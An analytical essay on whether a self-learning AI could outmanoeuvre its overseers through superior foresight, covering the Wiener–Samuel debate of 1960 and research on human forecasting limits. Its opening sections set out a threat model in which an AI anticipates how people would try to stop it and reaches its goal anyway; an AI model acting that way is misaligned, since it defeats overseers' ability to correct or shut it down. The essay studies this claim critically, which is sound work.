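# Human and machine foresight: could a self-learning AI outmanoeuvre people by predicting consequences better?

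## The claim, its premises and its terms

Foresight is the ability to predict the consequences of events and possible actions. People predict fairly well in areas they know. A bus driver knows how a wet road affects braking, and a shopkeeper knows roughly how a lower price affects milk sales. Their predictions get worse when the effects extend beyond those areas. The economist Herbert Simon named the underlying condition "bounded rationality", meaning that people make decisions with limited information, time and capacity to compute.

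One argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from this limit. A self-learning AI system improves from the outcomes of its own actions or predictions, without a person showing it the right answer. If such a system did not share the human limit, it could follow a chain of effects further than the people meant to oversee it. It could then outmanoeuvre them by anticipating how people would try to stop it and reaching its goal anyway.

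In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that learning machines may outpace their operators. Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Four months later, Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a checkers program that learned from its own games, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*.

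### Five premises

The argument contains at least five separate claims, and a reasonable person could accept some and reject the rest.

1. People foresee consequences poorly outside narrow areas.
2. A self-learning system need not share that limit.
3. The world is predictable beyond the level that people reach.
4. Better prediction gives an advantage over people who can respond.
5. Oversight, meaning people's ability to judge, correct or stop what an AI does, depends on people foreseeing what the AI's actions will cause.

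Evidence for premise 1 supports premise 3 only where people failed to predict something that could have been predicted. Every outcome involves some irreducible uncertainty, which no forecaster could remove with the information obtainable beforehand. If experts do badly at predicting wars five years ahead, and most of their error comes from this uncertainty, a machine free of every human limit would do about as badly.

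Premise 4 introduces human opponents. Unlike the weather, people react to being predicted, and they change their plans when they suspect that someone has guessed them. They also have resources that prediction does not supply, such as money, legal authority, greater numbers and access to the power switch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts strategic planning among the abilities that could let a machine gain power over people, but it is an open question how much of that power would come from prediction alone.

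Premise 5 is too strong. A person can oversee a process without foreseeing anything, by letting it run, watching what happens and undoing the damage, as farmers and editors routinely do. This method fails when the effects arrive faster than anyone can react, when nobody can undo them, or when the harm stays hidden until late. So the premise holds only for some actions, and much of the practical problem is telling which ones.

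Different conclusions need different subsets of the five.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| A machine could forecast better than people do | 1, 2 and 3 |
| A machine could out-plan people who try to stop it | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| People cannot reliably approve an AI's actions by judging the consequences beforehand | 1 and 5 |
| People could lose control to a machine that out-plans them | All five, and a machine whose goal conflicts with theirs |

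The third row matters most for the practical questions because it doesn't require a clever machine. A system with mediocre foresight is hard to approve in advance when its overseers also have mediocre foresight in the area where it acts. Proof that AI systems predict badly would therefore refute the claim about out-planning but would not solve the approval problem. Poor prediction might even make approval harder, since nobody involved would know what was coming.

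The last row requires a reason to expect that a machine would have a goal its overseers opposed, and none of the premises gives one. They concern only what a machine could do if it had such a goal. Samuel's argument in the 1960 dispute was largely about this gap.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener's article began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and it first disputes the popular reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it, so the machine must stay under their control. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* traces this view to 1842, when Ada Lovelace cautioned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1887 that every reasoning machine is "destitute of all originality". Alan Turing answered in 1950 that people can order a computer to be original by programming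 it to give answers that they cannot predict. People continued to repeat the reassurance after that, and Good (1962) recalled a cliché heard at computing symposia that a computer does only what its program tells it to do, "except when it goes wrong".

Wiener's objection was mostly about time. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they cannot count on understanding it before it acts. If a machine is faster than its operators, their criticism of what it does may come long after it could help, even if the machine is no more intelligent than they are. He compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees but stops the car only after it has hit the wall.

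Wiener used the checkers program as evidence that learning makes this worse. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move on a fixed list of factors, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move. It multiplies each factor by a weight and plays the move with the highest total. An opponent soon learns how such a program plays and can trick it the same way twice. The learning version periodically stops to review the record of past games, looks for the weights that best separate wins from losses, and resumes play with them. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. People still supplied the list of factors, but the weights and tactics came from the programs, and people who had played against them called the tactics original.

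Wiener then argued that people steer by feedback, so an off switch helps only someone who knows when to press it. He compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can no longer sense his body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it at any time, but he lacked the information to know that he should.

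This leads Wiener to the warning that later writers quote: if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to interfere with, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) reads the passage as an early description of the value alignment problem, the difficulty of matching a machine's goals to human values that people can hardly put into words. That reading is fair, but for the question of foresight, the condition that people cannot interfere matters more than the advice about purpose, because an owner who could predict the pile of bottles would not need a perfectly worded purpose. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), which discusses the ethics of AI in education, holds that practitioners largely missed the significance of part of Wiener's warning until machine learning moved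 from the laboratory into everyday use.

Samuel disagreed. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of his reply, which is that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, barring a malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In the wording that Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* prints, Samuel directs that clause at Wiener by name. He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, he wrote, is to believe in magic or that human will is an illusion. He took the same view in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

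He also had to explain the harder fact that his own program beat him. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported his explanation that the program used no technique unknown to people. It won through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. This is true, but it concedes most of what Wiener needed. An overseer who would need years to follow an analysis cannot check it before the machine acts, however unimaginative the analysis is.

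The claim that nothing comes out which nobody put in is true about causes, since Samuel wrote the learning rules and the program followed them. But it is false about foresight. Samuel lost to the program, and he could have played as well as it did if he had been able to predict its moves in time. He could still predict that the program would probably win. So a person may foresee where a machine's plan will end without foreseeing the steps, which is reassuring if the person wants that end and the steps do no harm.

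Samuel's point that machines have no will also holds, and it seriously weakens one part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared the machine to a clever Greek slave who comes to dominate a duller Roman master, which assumes a machine with wishes of its own. The factory example and Wiener's military example don't assume this. In the military example, a machine is trained on war games whose scoring does not match what the country actually wants, and it wins on points by sacrificing national survival. Both examples require only a badly specified purpose and a correction that comes too late, so Samuel's denial of machine will does not affect them. Wiener himself sounded close to Samuel in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he said that the danger "is essentially intellectual laziness" in people who have no realistic idea of what machines can and cannot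 do.

The weakest part of Samuel's case is his assumption that instructing a machine takes more understanding than the machine ends up with. He told Burck that people would stay ahead of machines because machines could improve only as people came to understand thinking better. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of its makers. Researchers were already building small devices whose connections grew stronger with success, among them Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers. Samuel thought anyone building a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Nobody has built one, but today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, distant relatives of the Perceptron, and they have improved without the understanding that Samuel thought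 necessary.

The argument still bothered Samuel two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), a comment on an earlier paper of Wiener's, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952, when he believed that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. The letter accompanying Samuel's draft added that Wiener would have worried much more had he foreseen the progress since then. Freethink, too, counts Wiener among the prophets who were wrong. That is reasonable for the mass unemployment he expected, but less so for the 1960 article, whose main claim applies only if machines act faster than people can understand them.

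None of these specialists reliably predicted the future of his own subject. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Burck reported that he still stood by this in 1964. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. A few remembered forecasts are not a fair sample of expert judgement, but they show why premise 1 can look plausible even within a field.

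### Specialisation on both sides

The most natural objection to the argument is that skill at prediction comes from specialised learning. This objection has two forms, each against a different premise.

Applied to people, the objection is that specialists can make up for the limits of individual foresight. A structural engineer can foresee what a load will do to a beam, and a society with enough specialists can send each question to someone who knows the answer. This counts against premise 1, and also against premise 5 if the specialists can check an AI's plan piece by piece. But premise 1 already makes an exception for narrow areas. In Wiener's factory, the production engineer may predict output perfectly and the sales manager may predict demand well. The owner still goes bankrupt if neither thinks to ask the other. Division of labour helps with effects that stay within one field, but it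 helps with effects that cross fields only if somebody notices the connection.

Machines' skill may be just as narrow, limited to the situations their training covered. This objection counts against premise 2, and Wiener's own article contains early evidence for it. The checkers programs that beat their makers played the endgame badly because they used the same strategy throughout. That strategy suited a crowded board but failed on a nearly empty one, where a player needs to get into position rather than attack. Wiener's remedy was a separate round of learning for the late stage of the game. This works in checkers because anyone can see when the board has emptied and can play more games to learn from. He saw no such remedy for war, because getting enough real experience to train the machine would probably wipe out humanity first, and the techniques of war would change before the machine had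 learned from that experience.

Psychologists call a learning environment "kind" if it gives quick and accurate feedback, and "wicked" if its feedback is late, missing or misleading. Checkers is a kind environment, and nuclear war is among the most wicked.

People sometimes offer both forms of the objection together as reassurance, but the two are hard to combine. If specialised practice with good feedback gives people foresight, it should do the same for a machine with the same feedback, and the machine may get through the practice much faster. A program that surpasses its maker after less than a day of play supports premise 2, at least in kind environments. The reassurance then has to come from wicked environments, where human specialists are short of feedback too. The remaining comparison is of breadth: how many areas each side has learned, how well the learning carries from one to the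 next, and which side notices first that a situation has left the area it knows.

### Events, actions and long tasks

The word "prediction" covers abilities that can come apart, and the bottle factory is enough to separate them.

An event forecast is about what will happen anyway, such as how many bottles the public will buy next year. A conditional forecast is about what will happen if someone takes a given action, such as how much stock the warehouse will hold in June if the factory runs at full output until then. Choosing well between actions requires a conditional forecast for each one.

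Skill at predicting what will happen does not guarantee skill at conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a particular action. Suppose that orders for packing crates rise every year shortly before bottle sales do. A forecaster can use crate orders to predict sales accurately, but an owner who orders extra crates will not sell more bottles as a result, because crate orders don't cause sales. Conditional forecasts require knowledge of what causes what. A system that plans gets them from a world model, an internal model that it uses to predict what follows from an action.

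Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. An event forecast can be checked once the date arrives, but a conditional forecast can be checked only for the action that someone actually took. If the owner cuts production in January, nobody will find out how many bottles full output would have left in the warehouse. This missing feedback makes conditional forecasting harder for both people and machines to learn. It also means that good results in forecasting tournaments, where most questions are about events, bear much more directly on premises 1 to 3 than on premises 4 and 5. Outmanoeuvring an opponent and approving an action both depend on conditional forecasts.

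Wiener gave a good example of conditional prediction in a contest. Theorists of perfect play assume an opponent who always makes the best reply. Wiener argued that Admiral Nelson planned against the continental navies he actually faced, whose inexperience he could judge from their record, and so could take risks that would have been foolish against a perfect enemy. Nelson benefited from predicting what particular people would do in response to a particular move. He also had the more skilful fleet, so we can't tell from this example how much his predictions would have helped without that advantage.

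Carrying out a long task is different again. The horizon of a prediction or plan is how far ahead it reaches, in time or in steps. If each step of a 50-step plan turns out as predicted 98% of the time, errors are independent, and any one error ruins the plan, then the plan works with probability 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The chance of success falls below one half after about 34 steps. With 99% accuracy per step, it falls below one half after about 69 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

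This arithmetic doesn't apply to a system that checks the result of each step and corrects its mistakes. Such a system can finish a task that takes days while predicting little further than its next move, so success at long tasks is weak evidence that a system can predict far ahead. The exception is a task with an early step that nobody can undo, because the system has to be right about that step before taking it.

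### Scoring a forecast

Comparing the foresight of people and machines takes a common measure, and for forecasts of events the usual one is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over many questions the score is the average:

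Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave on question i, and oᵢ is the outcome. A lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. Tournament organisers rank people by scores like this, and superforecasters are those whose records put them in the most accurate few per cent.

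Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalises overconfidence. If events in a set happen 70% of the time and a forecaster cannot tell them apart, saying 70% each time gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time. If events happen with frequency q and the forecaster always says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q. Reducing the second term requires information that helps distinguish the events that will happen from those that will not. If no such information can be obtained beforehand, the second term is the irreducible uncertainty, and no forecaster, human or machine, can expect to score below it.

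Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely occur. Calibration is useful, but a well-calibrated forecaster may still know little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at exactly those rates. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.09, entirely because she can distinguish the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

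Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, since easy questions improve everyone's score. The average also gives every question equal weight. A forecaster who gives 1% to a catastrophe that then happens scores 0.98 on that question, but over a thousand questions that error adds less than 0.001 to the average.

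## How well people foresee consequences

Economists long modelled a decision-maker who had complete information about the options, foresaw perfectly what each would lead to, and could work out which was best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) proposed replacing this decision-maker with one that has only the information and reasoning ability of a real organism. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

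One of his examples was chess. To find a perfect move, a player could in principle trace every line of play to its end, assuming the best reply at each turn. This would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, so no computer could do it either. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made a similar point about beliefs in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). A computer checking 138 independent beliefs for consistency, one combination at a time, would not finish within the age of the universe, even if each check took only as long as light needs to cross a proton. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some philosophers see the impossibility of a complete check as a reason not to demand complete consistency from people. Bounded rationality in this broad sense applies to machines too, although their bounds can be wider.

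Simon thought that people cope by "satisficing", which means setting a minimum acceptable result, looking at the options one after another, and taking the first that is good enough. A family might want three bedrooms, an affordable price and a commute under an hour, and buy the first house that offers all three. They don't need to predict how life would go in every house on the market, but they also don't predict anything missing from their list, such as whether the river will flood the ground floor in ten years.

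Whether this is a weakness depends on how much effort thinking takes. Simon at first described satisficers as people who "have not the wits to maximize". The statistician I. J. Good pointed out that deliberation takes time and effort, so a sensible person limits it. As an extreme case, the decision theorist Leonard Savage noted that the standard theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Stopping early can be the right decision, though it leaves the person just as ignorant of what comes next.

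### How many steps ahead people look

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is small. George Miller put its capacity at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the figure to about four. An item can be a familiar group, such as a well-known arrangement of chess pieces, so practice lets people hold more information at once. Even so, a plan with three options at each of five steps has 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, and people can examine only a few of them.

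People tend to stop thinking through a plan when it leads to something unpleasant. Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked volunteers to plan sequences of moves that won or lost points. The volunteers stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as they met a large loss, even when stopping greatly lowered their score. An ordinary dislike of losing did not fully explain this. Someone who plans this way will miss benefits that come after a painful first step.

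The most careful measurement of how far people look ahead comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). The experiments used a version of noughts and crosses in which two players each try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The game is easy to learn, but it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, too many to memorise.

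Nobody can directly observe how far ahead a player is thinking, so the researchers inferred it from the moves. They used a computer model that scores a position by a weighted count of useful patterns of pieces. The model then searches ahead along the most promising line of play, revises its scores and repeats these steps, pruning moves that score badly. It also includes random noise and sometimes skips a pattern, so that it makes mistakes as people do. The researchers adjusted the model's settings to match each player's choices and then measured planning depth, which is the number of moves by both players in the best line of the model's search.

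The model predicted about 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it, far more than random guessing would on a board with so many free squares. Its search also matched where players looked on the board. Observers who knew the game could tell its play from human play only 55% of the time.

Estimated planning depth was four to six moves. In one experiment, 30 people played over five sessions, and their depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total. A thousand users of a mobile version gained nearly one move over a hundred games. Beginners looked about five moves ahead and practised players about six. These figures may be too high, because the model plans only the first few moves concretely, and a version that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower depths. The "experts" had played only about a hundred games, so the result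 is weak evidence about people with ten years of practice.

Over the five sessions, players gained 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attributed 36 of these points, less than half, to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. In a separate experiment, players planned slightly deeper with 20 seconds per move than with 5, but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more patterns.

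People new to a game seem to look fewer moves ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* models their reasoning with a shallower search than its expert model, whose depth of about five moves comes from the four-in-a-row data. People also adjust their depth to the problem. The phone puzzles in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* required plans of one to eight steps, and players tended to start with the shallowest plan that would work. Chess researchers have argued for decades over whether masters look further ahead or simply recognise more patterns. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) welcome the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to that debate but note that the game is relatively simple.

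### Delayed effects and feedback

Unlike moves in a board game, which take effect at once, many real decisions take effect weeks or years later, after other people have reacted to them. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied such decisions with the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT had developed to teach management students. Four players run a supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they have received and order more beer from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1.00. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand.

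The customers' orders changed only once, rising from four cases a week to eight in week five, yet the teams produced a boom and a bust. As stocks fell, players ordered more, and the swings in orders grew from the retailer to the factory. By about week 20, the average factory was ordering 32 cases a week to supply customers who wanted eight. Then the beer arrived, stocks piled up and orders collapsed.

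| Position | Players' average cost | Benchmark cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $383 | $46 | 8.3 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 | 12.7 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 | 11.7 |
| Factory | $380 | $54 | 7.0 |
| Whole team | $2,028 | $204 | 9.9 |

These are averages over the 11 games, out of 48, that had reliable records. Results in the discarded games tended to be slightly worse. The true optimum was too hard to calculate, so the benchmark is the cost of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Perfect play would cost the same or less, so the gap between the players and perfect play was at least tenfold. But Sterman chose the rule's settings by simulating the same game, including the change in demand, which gave the benchmark an advantage over the players, who could not know about that change.

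The same rule, with different settings, also describes what the players did:

Order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. The setting α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of both was 1. The players' average β was 0.34, so they ordered as if about two-thirds of the beer on its way to them did not exist. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who keeps ordering dinners until the first one arrives. One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. With a steady shortfall of 20 cases and a three-week delay, such a player would order 13 cases a week for three weeks, or 39 in all, before the first 13 arrived.

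Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought the customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell. They blamed the customers for a cycle that the teams had created, and many said that better forecasts of demand would have helped. Those would have been event forecasts, but the players needed a conditional forecast of the effects of their own orders. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested a version in which every player knew how likely each level of demand was. They also removed the usual operational reasons for orders to swing, but the swings still grew along the chain. This is good evidence for premise 1, because each player understood one part of the chain and the damage came from the connections between the parts.

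People also misjudge how quantities accumulate, even when they are alone and nothing is hidden. A bath keeps filling as long as more water enters than leaves, even while someone is turning the tap down. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, showed students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Nearly all of them could say when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, which is when the number leaving overtakes the number entering. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) found that most of the MIT graduate students they tested made the same error about climate change, believing that atmospheric carbon dioxide could level off while emissions still exceeded removals. The way the problem is presented explains part of this failure, since Fischer, Degen and Funke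 (2015) got better answers by describing the flows in words.

In *The Logic of Failure* (1989), the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes his experiments in which people ran simulated communities. In one, 12 participants had almost unlimited power over Tanaland, a fictional region of East Africa, for ten simulated years. They typically improved both medical care and the food supply, and conditions got better for a while, but then the population outgrew the food supply and famine followed. In another, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. Some did well, but intelligence test scores did not predict which ones. The successful mayors asked why things happened and checked what their earlier decisions had done, while others gave orders and never looked at the results.

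Dörner's simulations are weaker evidence than the beer game. He set the rules of cause and effect, the participants had to discover them, and there is no benchmark for how well a careful newcomer could have done. The differences between the mayors are more informative, because they ran the same town and got very different results. Mayors who checked the effects of each decision made up for some of the foresight they lacked.

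### Exponential growth

Tanaland's famine happened partly because the population grew by a percentage each year, while participants tended to increase the food supply by fixed amounts. People find percentage growth very hard to judge.

Suppose a disease has infected 100 people and the number of cases doubles every 3 days. After 30 days it has doubled ten times, so there are 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 cases. If the disease instead adds 100 cases every 3 days, there are 100 + 10 × 100 = 1,100. Both outbreaks have 200 cases on day 3, and on day 6 they have 400 and 300. Someone who extends the doubling outbreak's first 3 days of growth in a straight line will underestimate the number of cases on day 30 by a factor of more than 90.

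In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them did not help, nor did everyday experience with growing quantities. The bias can apparently be reduced, though. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans underestimated the growth of coronavirus cases early in the pandemic, and that correcting this error increased support for social distancing.

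Exponential growth is hard to predict even when people know it is exponential. If 100 cases double every 3 days, there will be 102,400 after 30 days, but only about 18,100 if they double every 4 days. A small error in the rate becomes a very large error in the result, and nobody knows the rate precisely early in an outbreak. Real growth also slows eventually, and forecasters can't use the formula to work out when.

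### Consequences that people don't look for

All of these studies gave people a quantity to predict or control. Outside the laboratory, people first have to think of what to predict. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why deliberate actions have effects that nobody expected.

The most familiar reason Merton gave for unforeseen consequences is ignorance. Some effects depend on so many circumstances that nobody can work them out, and gathering more knowledge takes time that people need for other things. His next reason is error, especially repeating an action because it worked before, without checking whether the situation has changed. He also blamed basic values, which can make people feel obliged to act whatever the consequences. His example was Max Weber's account of Protestant asceticism, in which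 hard work and thrift produced wealth that weakened the ascetic life. Finally, a public prediction can change what people do and so become false. Merton thought Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had helped to spread labour organisations, which then slowed the process Marx predicted.

The remaining reason, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", matters most here. People can want the immediate result of an action so much that they don't consider its other effects. According to the argument about AI, people have this narrow view, but it differs from the limits that the experiments measured. A beer-game player tries to control the stock and fails, whereas someone intent on an immediate result may be able to foresee the side effects but never looks for them.

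More computing power would not fix this. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have estimated demand by hand. If he gives a machine the single goal of maximum output, he gives it his own narrow interest. The machine may predict the unsold stock correctly, but its goal gives it no reason to stop. Merton classified the reasons and gave historical examples, but he did not measure how often each one operates. We therefore cannot tell from his essay how much human short-sightedness comes from not trying to foresee consequences and how much comes from being unable to, and a machine has a clear advantage only where people are unable to.

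### Experts and simple rules

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether years of studying a subject help experts predict better. From the mid-1980s, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, then compared the estimates with what happened. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a government's share of the economy staying about the same, rising or falling.

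He compared the experts with several alternatives that required little or no expertise. One assigned equal probabilities to all outcomes. Others used the past frequency of each outcome or assumed that the latest trend would continue. He also compared the experts with statistical models and with educated people forecasting outside their own field.

As a group, the experts were about as accurate as someone who gave every outcome the same probability. They did worse than simple extrapolation and much worse than the statistical models. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened anyway, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists were no better in their own field than well-informed outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, but even they fell short of the statistical models. In later forecasting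 tournaments, though, Tetlock found a small group of much better forecasters.

The comparison with simple rules is more useful than the experts' poor scores alone. The rules forecast the same events, so at least some of the experts' error was avoidable. The study therefore gives some support to premise 3 as well as premise 1. It also casts doubt on premise 1's exception for narrow areas, since political experts did badly within their own specialities. However, Tetlock mostly asked about events, so his results are weaker evidence of how well experts foresee the effects of a policy they recommend.

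The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Meehl's 1954 review, which found that a weighted sum of a few measurements predicted numerical outcomes better than clinicians' intuition did. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even equal weights could beat the clinicians. One of his rules scored marriages by subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they had sex. Only 2 of 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. The rule assessed the current state of a marriage rather than forecasting its future, but it shows how little calculation a useful rule may need. Similarly, when Sterman replaced players in the beer game with the rule that best described their own behaviour, costs fell by about 5%, because the rule was more consistent than they were.

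### The defence of simple thinking

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that mental shortcuts are not always defects. A roulette player knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and can calculate the best bet. People usually lack this information in the rest of life, and a simple method can then predict better than a sophisticated one.

The reason is statistical. A forecasting method's expected squared error has three parts:

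Expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because the method is too simple or makes a wrong assumption. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the method to the accidents of one limited sample. Noise is the uncertainty that no method can remove. A complex method usually has less bias but more variance, because it has more settings to fit. With little data, the extra variance can add more error than the reduced bias removes.

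In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared methods on 20 problems, such as judging which of two cities has more homelessness. Multiple regression, which calculates the best weight for each clue, was right 77% of the time on the data used to fit it but only 68% of the time on new data. Tallying, which just counts the clues for and against, scored 73% and 69%. The differences are small, but regression's extra calculation did not make it more accurate on new data.

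This defence leaves out the problem of choosing the right rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a later comparison in which almost every data set had some simple rule of this kind that did well, but no single rule did well on all of them. People have to choose a rule before they know whether it will work, and a bad choice can cancel the advantage of simplicity.

The defence weakens the case against human look-ahead. Planning beyond five or six moves may bring little benefit in a game, and the phone puzzles suggest that people plan further when they have to. The defence also partly excuses the underestimation of exponential growth, because most growth people see in daily life slows down. This excuse is weaker in the early weeks of an epidemic, when waiting for growth to slow can be disastrous.

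The case for using shortcuts under uncertainty is much weaker for the beer-game players. Sterman's benchmark was also a simple rule, and it used the same limited information that the players had each week. The players failed because they ignored the beer they had already ordered, which is a mistake however uncertain the situation is. The department-store error is still an error too, since the graph contained everything needed for the answer. So is abandoning a plan at the first large loss, at least where this made the volunteers' results much worse. Merton's immediate interest affects which consequences people consider, so a better method of prediction would not correct it.

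Tetlock's results fit the defence of simple rules well, because some of the rules that beat his experts were very simple. How much better a machine could do than experts depends on why they fail. A machine with more capacity has a large advantage if experts cannot calculate enough, but if they read too much into thin evidence, a machine with the same evidence may do little better than a simple rule.

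## When specialised learning gives people reliable foresight

Tetlock's experts had followed politics for years and still forecast no better than well-informed outsiders. Some specialists do much better. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. The objection that specialists make up for the limits of individual foresight relies on people like these nurses. Its strength depends on which specialists learn to predict reliably and whether they can combine what they know.

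### Regular cues and practice with feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues. The two had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes.

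The nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn the cues, though at first they couldn't explain how they knew a baby was sick. Researchers identified the cues by interviewing the nurses in detail. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Cues can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because better bets reliably improve a player's chances, even though a good player loses many hands.

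Feedback can be quick and clear and still mislead. Robin Hogarth, the psychologist who introduced the idea of wicked environments, gave the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His event forecasts kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. He lacked a conditional forecast of the effect of his own examination, and he didn't notice because his event forecasts were so accurate.

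An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each would perform. He felt just as sure about later candidates even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

### Weather, fires and share prices

Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They know how weather systems develop, they have plenty of current data, and they soon find out whether it rained. Hogarth used the meteorologist as his example of someone working in a kind environment, according to the education blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). Forecasters also appear to be particularly well calibrated. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* attributes this to the feedback they get. They do less well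 with hail, perhaps because they get less practice at forecasting it.

Fire commanders have to predict how a burning building will behave and what will happen if they send a crew inside. Klein and two colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one plan, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders recognised that plan from more than a decade of real and imagined fires. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and moved to another plan only if they couldn't fix it. This is conditional forecasting, and it works while the fire resembles earlier ones. It can fail in a skyscraper where the steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. The evidence is also weaker than for weather forecasting, because Klein's field mostly identifies experts by their colleagues' opinion and so has no measure of accuracy comparable to the meteorologists'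 calibration.

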